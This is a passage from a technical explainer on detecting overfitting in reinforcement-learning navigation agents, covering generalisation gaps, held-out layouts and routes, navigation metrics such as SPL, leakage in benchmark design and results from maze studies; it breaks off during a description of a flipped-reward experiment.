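# Testing whether reinforcement-learning navigation agents overfit: random routes, varied pedestrians and unseen layouts

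## What overfitting means for an agent that learns to navigate

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error: the program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train robots and simulated cars to reach a destination without hitting anything. Such a program overfits when its good results depend on peculiarities of the places where it trained, so that it does worse in new places. For example, a delivery robot trained in one warehouse could get the same score there by learning to steer round shelves or by memorising that it should turn left after eleven metres.

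### A navigation agent, step by step

An agent is a program that learns and acts. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple agent that drives a simulated wheeled robot along a 10-metre path through a tight obstacle course. At every time step, the agent receives the goal's position relative to the robot and a laser scan, which lists the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. Many other agents get camera images instead of a scan. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, and the simulator moves the robot accordingly. This repeats until the robot reaches the goal, hits something or uses up its 80 seconds. One such attempt is called an episode.

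The reward at each step is

reward = 20 × g + (d_before − d_after) − 4 × h

where g is 1 if the robot has reached the goal and 0 otherwise, h is 1 if it has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and the bracket holds the distance to the goal before and after the step. Over an episode the brackets add up to the total distance gained, so a robot that starts 10 metres from the goal and gets there earns about 10 for progress and 20 for arriving. The progress term looks like a detail, but Xu and colleagues found that training did not succeed without it.

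Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours the quicker route. Over millions of steps, a learning algorithm shifts the network's weights towards actions that led to a higher return. The return doesn't depend on why an action worked, so if the same course comes up in every episode, a policy that ties one laser pattern to one turn gets as high a return as one that steers round obstacles in general.

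The agent also has only a partial view, since a laser does not pass through walls and a camera covers only what is in front of it. Murphy points out that one image of a door may fit many different places, each of which calls for a different action. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a real robot in a maze-like course. A policy that received only the last few scans drove into a dead end, came out, and drove into it again. A policy with a memory layer entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another, and then drove to the goal. In a familiar building, a policy can work without such memory because training has already tied each view to the turn that worked there, but that turn may be wrong at the same door in another building.

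### Contexts

An episode's context is everything that is fixed at its start and can differ from one episode to the next: the layout (walls, roads, doors, crossings), the route (the start, the goal and the path between them), how pedestrians or other traffic behave, and how things look.

The standard formal description comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who build on earlier work. Its core is the Markov decision process, a model in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken. A contextual Markov decision process is a whole family of these, one for each context:

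M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s|c), p(c))

S is the set of states, such as the robot's position and heading. A is the set of actions and O the set of observations. R gives the reward, and T gives the probability of each next state. C is the set of contexts, and p(c) is the probability of drawing context c at the start of an episode. Given c, p(s|c) is the probability of starting in state s, and φ turns the state and the context into what the agent observes. The context must stay the same until the episode ends. It can affect the rewards, how things move, the starting point and the observations; only the set of actions is always the same. If c is fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with one building, one route and one kind of crowd.

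The tester then picks two sets of contexts, C_train for training and C_test for testing. The test set is held out if it is not used in training or in any development choice, such as when to stop training or which of several networks to keep. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training in the new contexts. Murphy distinguishes generalisation to new contexts from an older sense of the term, in which an agent copes with new states inside one environment. A robot that drives well when it starts from a new corner of its training warehouse has generalised in the older sense, but it may still fail in a different warehouse.

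### The generalisation gap and what it can hide

The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues write as

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Here π is the policy, and R(π, C) is its average return over the contexts in C. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) defines the same quantity using random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its starting conditions. The gap is then the average return over the training seeds minus the average return over a separate set of test seeds. Any other score can replace return. For example, if an agent reaches its goal in 475 of 500 episodes on the training layouts and in 300 of 500 on held-out layouts, its success rates are 95% and 60%, and the gap is 35 percentage points.

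An agent can score low on a test without having overfit. In the invented figures below, three agents all reach 60% on held-out layouts. The last two columns give the success rate of a reference agent, a planner that has not trained on the training layouts. It runs on the same tests to show how hard they are.

| What happened | Agent, training layouts | Agent, held-out layouts | Gap | Reference, training layouts | Reference, held-out layouts |
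|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 95% | 60% | 35 | 97% | 96% |
| Failure to learn | 62% | 60% | 2 | 97% | 96% |
| Harder test | 95% | 60% | 35 | 97% | 62% |

The agent that failed to learn has almost no gap between its training and test scores. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that a test set drawn in a different way from the training set may simply be easier or harder. The overfitted agent and the agent that met a harder test have identical scores, and only comparison with the reference agent distinguishes them. Chance can also produce a gap of several points when there are few layouts or training runs.

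In real experiments, an agent may do worse on new maps both because they differ from its training maps and because they are harder. Jestel and colleagues built four generators of two-dimensional maps, including a "sparse" one that scatters obstacles over open ground and one that makes mazes. They trained a separate policy on each kind of map and tested every policy on 1,000 new maps of each kind. The policy trained on sparse maps succeeded on 99.5% of new sparse maps but only 3.3% of mazes, a fall of 96 points. Even the policy trained on mazes solved only 75.1% of new mazes, so about 24 points of that fall reflect how hard mazes are for this design of agent. Training on mazes would have recovered the other 72 or so.

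A simple path-following controller driving at 1 metre per second got through 96.8% of the mazes, so nearly all of them were passable. At 2 metres per second, it got through only 0.8%. It also followed a route computed from the complete map, which the learned policies in this comparison did not have. A reference agent's score is therefore a fair basis for comparison only if its speed and the information it had are also stated.

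A negative gap can also hide a failure to generalise. The policy trained on mazes scored 84.6% on sparse maps, better than on new mazes, which gives a gap of about minus 10 points. But the policy trained on sparse maps scored 99.5% on the same test, so the maze policy fell 15 points short of what was possible. It had learned a speed suited to corridors, and in the open it tended to overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out.

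Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy first by its test performance and reporting the gap beside it. They also suggest using the gap to choose between algorithms, since one with a slightly lower test score and a much smaller gap may be the safer choice for a new setting, where its results should stray less from those in training. This is reasonable if the new setting resembles the old test about as much as the test resembled training, but otherwise a small gap is weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform there.

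### Inside and outside the training range

The difficulty of a test depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) call it interpolation when all the test values fall within the limits of the training values, and extrapolation when they all fall outside. For an agent trained in corridors 1 to 2 metres wide, an unseen 1.4-metre corridor tests interpolation and a 0.8-metre corridor tests extrapolation.

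When two or more quantities vary, a test can fall between simple interpolation and full extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues imagine an agent that trains with friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a way the agent has never encountered, which they call combinatorial interpolation. In a building, the equivalent is an agent that has encountered narrow corridors only when they were empty and crowds only in wide halls, and now encounters a crowd in a narrow corridor. For full extrapolation, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to behave correctly at values it has never encountered, unless the designer builds in extra knowledge or a way to adapt. Researchers therefore often report interpolation and extrapolation results separately. For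 instance, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one set of contexts for training, one for tests inside the training range and one for tests outside it.

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply to layouts, because floor plans don't lie on a scale as corridor widths do. The map that a generator makes from seed 7, for example, is not halfway between those from seeds 6 and 8. The practical substitute is to count new maps from the same generator, with the same settings, as inside the range, and maps from a different generator as outside it. By that definition, the sparse-map policy of Jestel and colleagues interpolates almost perfectly but barely extrapolates to mazes. A claim that it generalises therefore needs to specify the kind of map.

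### The standard measures

Return is a poor measure to report because it depends on the weights in the reward formula. Under the formula above, a robot that stalls one metre short of the goal still collects about 9 points for progress. Most navigation studies instead report the success rate, collision rate and time-out rate, which are the shares of episodes that end in each way. An episode is a success if the agent reaches its goal without colliding or running out of time.

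How a policy fails matters as much as how often it succeeds, because a robot that hits things cannot share a corridor with people, whereas timing out is a nuisance. On mazes, the sparse-map policy drove into walls in 96.7% of episodes. A policy that Jestel and colleagues trained on all four kinds of map collided in 4.2% of mazes and timed out in 19.1%.

"Reaching the goal" needs a definition too. A working group's recommendations, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), require the agent to signal that it has finished when it is less than twice its own width from the goal, measured along the shortest walkable path. An agent on the wrong side of a wall therefore does not count as close. For robots that follow spoken or written directions, the usual threshold is 3 metres, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation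 of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). Success rates measured under these different rules are not comparable.

The same working group introduced a measure that also takes account of detours, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent can score 0.5 by taking the shortest path in half its episodes and failing the rest, or by always succeeding but travelling twice as far as necessary. SPL should therefore appear alongside the success rate. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.1% and an SPL of 58.2% for DD-PPO, a navigation agent trained by reinforcement learning. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives about 0.71, the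 average ratio of shortest path to actual path in the agent's successful episodes.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) explains that the same detour lowers SPL more on a short route than on a long one. SPL scores therefore cannot be compared between sets of episodes whose shortest paths differ much in length. If the held-out layouts happen to have shorter routes than the training layouts, SPL can fall without any overfitting.

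### Why the problem went unnoticed

For years researchers commonly tested agents in the environments where they had trained them. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) described this as customary on the field's most common benchmarks in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Anderson and colleagues found that practices in navigation research ranged from testing agents in entirely new places to testing them in scenes where they had already trained for days or weeks. When the training and test contexts are the same, the generalisation gap is zero by definition, however much the agent has memorised.

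Simulators made memorising easy because a simulator is a fixed program whose only noise comes from its random seed. Zhang and colleagues argued that with a fixed seed and enough data, a learner will exhaust that noise and inevitably memorise. Researchers also habitually tested agents in the training environment, which hid any gap between training and test performance and left little incentive to prevent overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers seldom applied the standard remedies for overfitting to these agents.

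Around 2018 several groups, including one that trained agents in randomly generated mazes, began to keep training and test levels separate and found a gap between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues have since argued that testing on held-out levels should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, with testing on the training levels treated as a special case.

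## Stating the claim and dividing the environments

A tester has to design most of a generalisation test before training starts. The conclusions the tester can draw depend on the claim being tested, which contexts are excluded from training, and which of those the developers also never look at.

### The claim

"The robot generalises" is too vague to test. "The car reaches its goal in unseen city blocks, among pedestrians who behave in unseen ways, in at least 90% of episodes" is better, because a bad result would contradict it. The terms "city block" and "ways" of behaving still need to be defined.

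In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) use the term "target distribution" for the conditions that a claim covers. They write this distribution as a pair (Θ, μ), where Θ is the set of environments and μ gives the probability of meeting each one. The probabilities matter as much as the set, because a car that fails at every roundabout could succeed in 95% of blocks if roundabouts are rare and in 60% if they are common.

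Whether an agent has overfitted also depends on the target distribution. Whiteson and colleagues use "fitting" for adapting an agent to the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, and "overfitting" for adapting it to the test at the expense of the target. A robot that memorises the fixed shelves of one warehouse has fitted its target if the company will only ever run it there, but it has overfitted if the company sells it to other warehouses.

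The claim should also state what the agent may know about a new place. Even in a zero-shot test, the agent might get a tour of the building first and use it to make a map. Anderson and colleagues ask researchers to measure and report any such exposure, for example by giving the agent's performance after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres of exploration.

### What varies, and what to hold out

The next step is to list everything that may differ between episodes and choose training and held-out values for each item. The values below are only examples.

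| Factor | In training | Held out | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Random starts and goals on 200 maps | New start and goal pairs on the same maps | Route length, number of turns |
| Layout | 200 maps | 50 new maps from the same generator | Routes, and often appearance |
| Pedestrian behaviour | Walkers who share the work of avoiding a collision | Walkers who never give way | How hard each route is |
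| Number of pedestrians | 0 to 10 | 15 to 20 | How often the way is blocked |
| Appearance | Daylight, 30 wall textures | Dusk, 10 new textures | How much the camera can pick up |
| Vehicle dynamics | Friction from 0.7 to 1.0 | Friction of 0.5 | Braking distance |

The tester should hold out the factors that the claim describes as unseen. The other factors can vary in the same way in training and testing, or stay fixed in both. If a factor stays fixed, the claim covers only its fixed value.

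Extrapolation is usually harder than interpolation. Kirk and colleagues expect the most trouble when a factor takes an entirely new value and its values have no natural order. A new kind of pedestrian behaviour is usually such a case.

The simulator has to allow these choices. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 21 generate at least some of their content from a random seed. When one seed fixes everything, the tester can choose how many seeds to train on but cannot change the pedestrians while keeping the same map. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that randomise the detail and leave the main factors under the researcher's control. A simple way to do this is to give the map, the route, the pedestrians and the textures separate seeds.

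### Training, validation and test sets

The agent learns on the training set. Whenever the developers make a choice by comparing scores, they use scores from the validation set. These choices include the learning rate and other hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust), the reward weights, the network design, and which checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to keep. They run the agent on the test set once, at the end.

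A claim about new layouts requires splitting the environments by layout. Splitting the episodes at random would put nearly every building in both the training and test sets. *NavVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate indoors, outdoors and between the two, splits by scene for this reason.

Room-to-Room, a dataset of written directions through scanned buildings, is an example of a full division. *VISTAv2* (2025) reports the numbers for a version in which the agent moves continuously. The training set has 10,819 episodes in 61 scenes. One validation set has 778 new episodes in 53 of the training scenes, and another has 1,839 episodes in 11 new scenes. The test set has 3,408 episodes in 18 further scenes. Despite its many episodes, the second validation set samples only 11 layouts.

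Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the reported result, even though the agent never trains on the test set. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and that a developer runs each on 100 separate test episodes. Chance will typically move each score by about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, which overstates the agent's success rate by 9 points. If the developer chooses the checkpoint on a validation set instead, its validation score will be inflated in the same way, but it will score about 60% on an untouched test set. A team that reads its test score, adjusts the reward and tests again gradually introduces the same bias.

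Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured this effect in real training. They let automatic tools choose the hyperparameters for Acrobot, a small task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, and then trained again with new random seeds. With one tool and one tuning seed, the average score (lower is better) was 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on the test seeds. Choosing settings at random and keeping the best, with three tuning seeds, gave 88 on the tuning seeds and 99 on the test seeds. More tuning seeds did not always help, since the first tool's test score was 465 with five. Only the seeds differed between tuning and testing in these experiments, whereas in navigation developers can also tune to the particular validation maps.

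A good score on unseen validation layouts does not rule out overfitting either. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) reports a model that beat the best existing models in unseen validation environments but did worse than them in unseen test environments. The paper suggests that the model's hyperparameters and design choices had overfitted to the validation environments. A harder test set alone would not explain the reversal, because the other models were tested on it too, but chance might if there were few environments. The paper adds that such results are rarely published because researchers tend to keep changing a model until it does well on the test set.

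### One change at a time, then several

If every factor changes at once, the tester cannot tell which one lowered the score. The tester should therefore start from familiar conditions and change one factor per test. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that control heating and ventilation, with separate benchmarks for changes to the goal, the building physics, the controls and the type of building. For driving, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same location.

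Layout can't change alone, because a route consists of places on a map and a new map has none of the old ones. *Benchmarking Interaction-Oriented Aerial Mobility across Heterogeneous Environments* (2026), a benchmark for flying agents, makes this explicit. Its "seen" test uses new routes in training scenes, and its "unseen" test changes both the routes and the scenes. A tester who compares training routes with new layouts will therefore charge the layout with the whole fall. These invented success rates show how a middle test divides it:

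| Test | Agent | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training routes, training layouts | 95% | 97% |
| New routes, training layouts | 85% | 97% |
| New routes, new layouts | 60% | 94% |

New routes account for 10 points of the 35-point generalisation gap, and new layouts account for the other 25. The reference agent also lost 3 points on the new layouts, which suggests that they are slightly harder and that about 22 of the 25 points come from unfamiliarity. This breakdown is valid only if the new routes in both kinds of layout have similar lengths and numbers of turns. For an agent with a camera, a new layout usually looks different as well, so the tester should use the training textures in new layouts before trying new textures.

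New routes in a layout used for training vary in how new they are to the agent. *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) describes an experiment that split training houses by floor, or by a line through the floor plan, and kept one side for training. Agents did better on paths that crossed training paths and in regions closer to the training data. It therefore helps to record how much of each new route the agent has already travelled in training.

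Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that appear only when changes are combined. Suppose, in the example above, new pedestrian behaviour alone lowers the score from 85% to 75%, and a new layout alone lowers it to 60%. If the two effects added up, the agent would score 50% with both changes. A score of 30% would be 20 points lower than that, perhaps because the agent can get round a pedestrian who won't give way only in layouts it was trained on.

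The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors, each with an old and a new setting, give 32 combinations. A smaller plan has seven tests: one with nothing changed, five with a single change each, and one with everything changed. If the score with everything changed is much lower than the single-change scores predict, the tester can then test pairs of changes.

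### Leakage

Leakage means that something from the test has reached the agent or its developers before the test.

The simplest mistake is to call a test "unseen" when it uses new routes on a training map. The walls, the junctions and often the view at each junction are familiar from training. Such a test fairly measures generalisation to new routes, but it should not be presented as evidence about new places. Training on one floor of a building and testing on another is a milder version of the same mistake, since the floors may share a plan and a style.

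A test on a new map can still repeat traffic scenarios from training. For example, a model may have trained hundreds of times on a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, then meet the same event on a different street. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that benchmarks built on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, typically test models on the scenarios they trained on, so success may reflect memory. Their own benchmark forbids training on its routes, its scenario definitions or the 3D objects it introduces. It allows models pretrained on large general collections of images or text, because nobody can practically trace what those collections contained.

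Information about the test environment reaches an agent most slowly through its developers. Whiteson and colleagues note that a developer with a public simulator can try unlimited designs and may know the environment thoroughly by the day of the test. In their extreme example, an "agent" for a well-known practice task has the best policy written in from the start, so it beats every agent that actually learns. Years of work on one public benchmark can unintentionally produce a weaker form of this effect, as researchers publish the designs that scored well and others build on them. Taboga and colleagues give this as a reason to create benchmarks in new fields.

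Whiteson and colleagues offer two remedies. In the open version, the developers know the generator, but the evaluator draws fresh environments from it after they submit the agent. This prevents tuning to particular maps, but not to patterns common to the generator's maps, such as corridors that always meet at right angles. In the secret version, the developers get a fixed set of sample environments and a third party keeps the generator hidden. This protects better and suits a competition, but the generator is hard to keep secret for the years over which a field compares methods. For a single project, the open version with one extra set of maps from a different source is probably the practical choice.

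### Reference agents, random agents and solvable tests

Gerstenecker and colleagues use a rule-based driver as their reference agent, which gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the altered ones. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also gets object positions, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. Harder driving conditions can hardly explain the 27-point fall, since the rule-based driver lost fewer than 2 points. Its score is good evidence that a competent driver can handle the altered routes. However, the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so the score is weaker evidence of how a driver would do without preparation.

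A second kind of comparison uses agents trained on the test contexts. Taboga and colleagues trained 100 specialists, one for each test building, to estimate the best their method could do there. Agents trained on other buildings did clearly worse than the specialists on the typical building and failed badly in a few. The specialists did not fail badly in those few, so the method could control them. Specialists require a lot of extra training, and developers must not use what they learn from specialists to adjust the agent under test.

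A random agent provides the lower reference point, the score that requires no skill. *Towards Learning a Generic Agent for Vision-and-Language Navigation via Pre-training* (2020) reports that in Room-to-Room, an agent that picks a random direction and takes five steps succeeds in 16% of episodes in familiar buildings, 16% in unfamiliar validation buildings and 13% in the test buildings. A trained agent that scores 20% on this benchmark has learned very little, whatever the gap between its scores in familiar and unfamiliar buildings.

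Every test must also be solvable. Kirk and colleagues note that a generator which scatters blocks on a grid will produce some unsolvable mazes. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, believe that more than 99% of the levels in their 16 games are solvable, but do not guarantee it. If 1% of levels are unsolvable, that hardly matters when agents score 60%, but it does matter when comparing two agents that score 98% and 99%.

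For a fixed layout, a path-search program can check whether a route wide enough for the robot connects the start to the goal, but not whether the robot can make the turns or arrive in time. *NavVerse* therefore includes runs that give the robot the correct path, to check that it can physically follow it. An existing agent that was not given the path found its target object in only 6.4% of episodes. Without the guided runs, that score could be due to either a weak agent or impossible episodes. With moving pedestrians, the most direct proof that an episode can be completed is a recorded success by some agent under the same speed and time limits.

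The tester should remove unsolvable contexts before running the trained agent, since removing them afterwards makes it easy to discard contexts just because the agent failed in them. Another planner should do this filtering, because if the reference agent decides which contexts stay, it will score close to 100% by construction and its score can no longer be used to measure difficulty.

### What to write down before training

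A short dated document is enough. It should contain:

- the claim, with the target distribution and any exposure to new places that the agent is allowed;
- the training and held-out values of each factor, and the lists of layouts or seeds in the training and validation sets;
- who holds the test set, or how they will draw it, and when they will open it;
- how the agent will meet its training contexts. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order and saw what looked like progress, but with levels in random order the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general;
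- the hyperparameters open to tuning, the tuning budget and the tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues ask for the same budget for every method in a comparison, and for test seeds that no one has used in tuning;
- the reference agent's speed and information, the random agent, and the method of checking that each context is solvable;
- the main measure, the number of layouts, episodes and training runs, and the result that would count as overfitting.

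The last item needs a numerical threshold. For layouts, it could read, "We will conclude that the agent has overfitted to its training layouts if its success rate falls at least 10 percentage points more than the reference agent's when both go from new routes in old layouts to new routes in new layouts, and if the uncertainty range for that difference excludes zero." In the example above, the agent's success rate falls by 25 points and the reference agent's by 3, so the difference of 22 exceeds the threshold. The 10-point threshold is a judgement about how large a drop the intended use can tolerate, and a hospital robot may need a stricter limit than a toy.

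The document should also set a minimum training score. If the agent scores below it, the team will report that the agent failed to learn and draw no conclusion about overfitting. The document should also specify that once the developers have changed the agent in response to a test score, the layouts used in that test become part of the validation set and the next test needs new ones.

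## Changing the start, goal and route every episode

The least demanding test of generalisation is a new route in a familiar layout. The simulator picks a different start and goal for each episode but keeps the walls in place. This prevents an agent from succeeding by repeating one memorised route, although it can still succeed if it memorises the layout.

### What random routes rule out

If nothing varies between episodes, an agent can ignore its sensors and replay a fixed list of actions, such as 40 steps forward, a left turn and 12 more steps. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that does this in Atari video games, which contain no randomness. The Brute stores the action sequences it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. In Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a neural network that picks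 its actions from the screen image, averaged 3,501.

To expose such programs, Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions. At each step the simulator sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats its last one:

executed action = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ, or aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

Here aₜ is the action the agent has just chosen, aₜ₋₁ is the one it chose a step earlier, and ζ is the stickiness, usually 0.25. A single delayed turn is enough to spoil the rest of a fixed list of actions. In a repeat of the Asterix experiment with sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123.

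The simplest fixed list of actions also fails when starts are random, since a list that works from one doorway does not work from another. Machado and colleagues note, however, that programs like the Brute still perform well, because the game remains fully predictable after the start. These programs presumably keep a separate list for each start.

If only the start varies, an agent that has learned a single path will fail, but an agent can still succeed by learning which way to turn at every point in the building to reach the goal. If the goal varies too, it can succeed by learning the building's layout. A map with 100 free squares has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible pairs of start and goal, but an agent that has memorised those squares and the walls between them can solve every pair.

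Developers randomise routes in training to prevent overfitting, because an agent then earns little reward by memorising a single trip. Random routes are also used in evaluation, to detect overfitting in an agent that trained on fewer of them. If the same generator supplies the routes for both, the evaluation will detect very little overfitting, since many of its routes will have come up in training. A team that randomises routes in training therefore has to reserve some starts and goals for the test.

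### Five stages from a fixed route to a new maze

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) varied the start, the goal and the layout in stages. Their agent moved through a simulated maze and received only the view ahead, its previous action and its previous reward. It was not given the goal's position. Its network had a recurrent layer, a kind of memory that carries information from one step to the next.

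An episode lasted 1,200 steps. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and the simulator put it back in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. An agent that remembers what it has explored should therefore get back to the goal faster than it first found it. The agent also earned a point for each apple it found, which encouraged early exploration, and lost 0.2 points for running into walls.

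| Stage | Start | Goal | Maze | What is enough for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | One memorised path |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | The way to one goal from every point |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | A memorised maze, and memory of where the goal was this time |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | The same, and recognising its own position after each restart |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | Exploring a maze, remembering it and using that memory |

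The researchers generated 1,100 mazes and kept 100 of them out of training. For the first four stages, they picked ten of the other 1,000, and trained and tested on one maze at a time. For the fifth stage, they trained on all 1,000.

They reported two measures besides reward. The first, which they took from earlier work, compares the time to find the goal with the average time to find it again:

Latency-1:>1 = (N − 1) × τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁), for N ≥ 2

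N is the number of times the agent reaches the goal in the episode, and τ₁ and τ_N are the steps at which it first and last does so. If an agent first reaches the goal at step 300 and then five more times, the last at step 1,050, N is 6 and the measure is 5 × 300 / 750 = 2, so the average return trip took half as long as the first search. A value of 1 means the agent gained nothing from having reached the goal before. The measure makes sense only if the agent does not know where the goal is when the episode begins. In stages 1 and 2, an agent that has learned the goal's position in training goes straight there the first time, so it scores about 1 even though it knows the maze perfectly.

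The second measure compares the length of the return trips with the shortest possible:

Distance-inefficiency = Σ dᵢ / Σ pᵢ

For return trip i, dᵢ is the distance the agent covered and pᵢ is the approximate length of the shortest path from where it restarted to the goal. A value of 1 means the agent took the shortest path every time, and 3 means it travelled three times as far as it needed to. The first search is excluded because the agent can't know the shortest path to a goal it hasn't found yet.

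With a fixed goal (stages 1 and 2), distance-inefficiency was close to 1. With a random goal in a fixed maze (stages 3 and 4), the average latency ratio was above 1, so the agents returned to the goal faster than they first found it, but they often took longer paths than necessary. In stage 5, the latency ratio was about 1 and distance-inefficiency was large. Dhiman and colleagues concluded that the agent did not use what it had explored.

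They describe this as a failure to transfer a skill to unseen mazes, but the stage 5 agent had trained on all ten mazes used in the comparison. These ten mazes were also used in the earlier stages, and they were among the agent's 1,000 training mazes. Because the agent failed to use its exploration even in these mazes, the result is a failure to learn the skill rather than overfitting, by the definitions used so far.

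### Reward went up while map use did not

Average reward on the 100 unseen mazes rose as the number of training mazes went from 10 to 100, then stayed level at 500 and 1,000. The other two measures gave no sign of map use at any number of training mazes. A tester who looked only at reward would miss this and conclude that the agent had learned to generalise by about 100 mazes and that more mazes added nothing. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a good average way of exploring, and that 100 mazes offered enough variety for this.

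Tests in two very simple mazes support this. Each maze had exactly two routes to the goal, one shorter than the other, and the agent had trained on all 1,000 random mazes. In the square maze, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8), about what chance would give, and it tended to set off in whatever direction it was facing. In the other maze, which had a junction where the initial heading did not matter, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (±35.1), but that spread is too wide for this maze to add much evidence. Changing the wall textures or removing the apples made no significant difference, so unfamiliar surroundings don't explain the result.

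The kind of overfitting a test can find therefore depends on what it measures. Reward on unseen mazes shows whether the agent's way of searching works in new places. Only comparing first and later visits shows whether the agent can learn its way around a place. A robot that searches collapsed buildings may need only the first ability, but a hospital robot that will work in the same corridors for years needs the second, which a good score in new buildings would not establish.

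Averaging the latency ratio over episodes, though, pushes it above 1 even for an agent with no memory. For example, an agent that wanders about might reach the goal twice per episode, once after 100 steps and once after 400, in random order. Half its episodes would have a ratio of 4 and half a ratio of 0.25, which averages to 2.1. The bias shrinks as the number of return trips grows. It can't have produced the negative result in stage 5, since it raises the ratio, but it makes the positive results in stages 3 and 4 less certain. One remedy is to average the first-visit times and the return times separately and then divide, which in the example gives 250 / 250 = 1. Episodes in which the agent reaches the goal fewer than twice have no ratio, so a tester should report how many there were.

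### The same training score with very different test scores

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018, a different team from Zhang, Ballas and Pineau) removed the need to explore by showing the agent the entire maze from above, drawn on a grid. The agent had to collect two objects worth 1 point each, avoid two worth −1 each, and then pick up a key worth 0.1, which ended the episode, for a maximum score of 2.1. It lost a point if it had not picked up the key within 200 steps. A level number determined the walls, the objects and where the agent started.

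They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on levels from a separate pool. In all three kinds of maze (an empty room, a room with scattered blocks, and a maze of tunnels), the agents reached the best possible training reward in every case, but their scores on new levels differed greatly. The table gives results in the empty room for agents with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of the image. Each figure is the average for the three agents with the best training reward.

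| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, the training score is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the agent that scores −0.1 on a new level from the one that scores 2.1. The type of network also affected scores on new levels. With 1,000 training levels, fully connected and convolutional networks both had perfect training scores, but fully connected networks scored 1.6 on new levels and convolutional ones scored 2.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the convolutional networks' shared filters, which treat an object the same way wherever it is in the room, as the rules of the game do.

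### The flipped-reward test

The two right-hand columns come from a test of how much an agent can memorise. In each training level, the simulator flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability. The level number determined the flips, so an object's reward always had the same sign in a given level. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and did not change the test levels.

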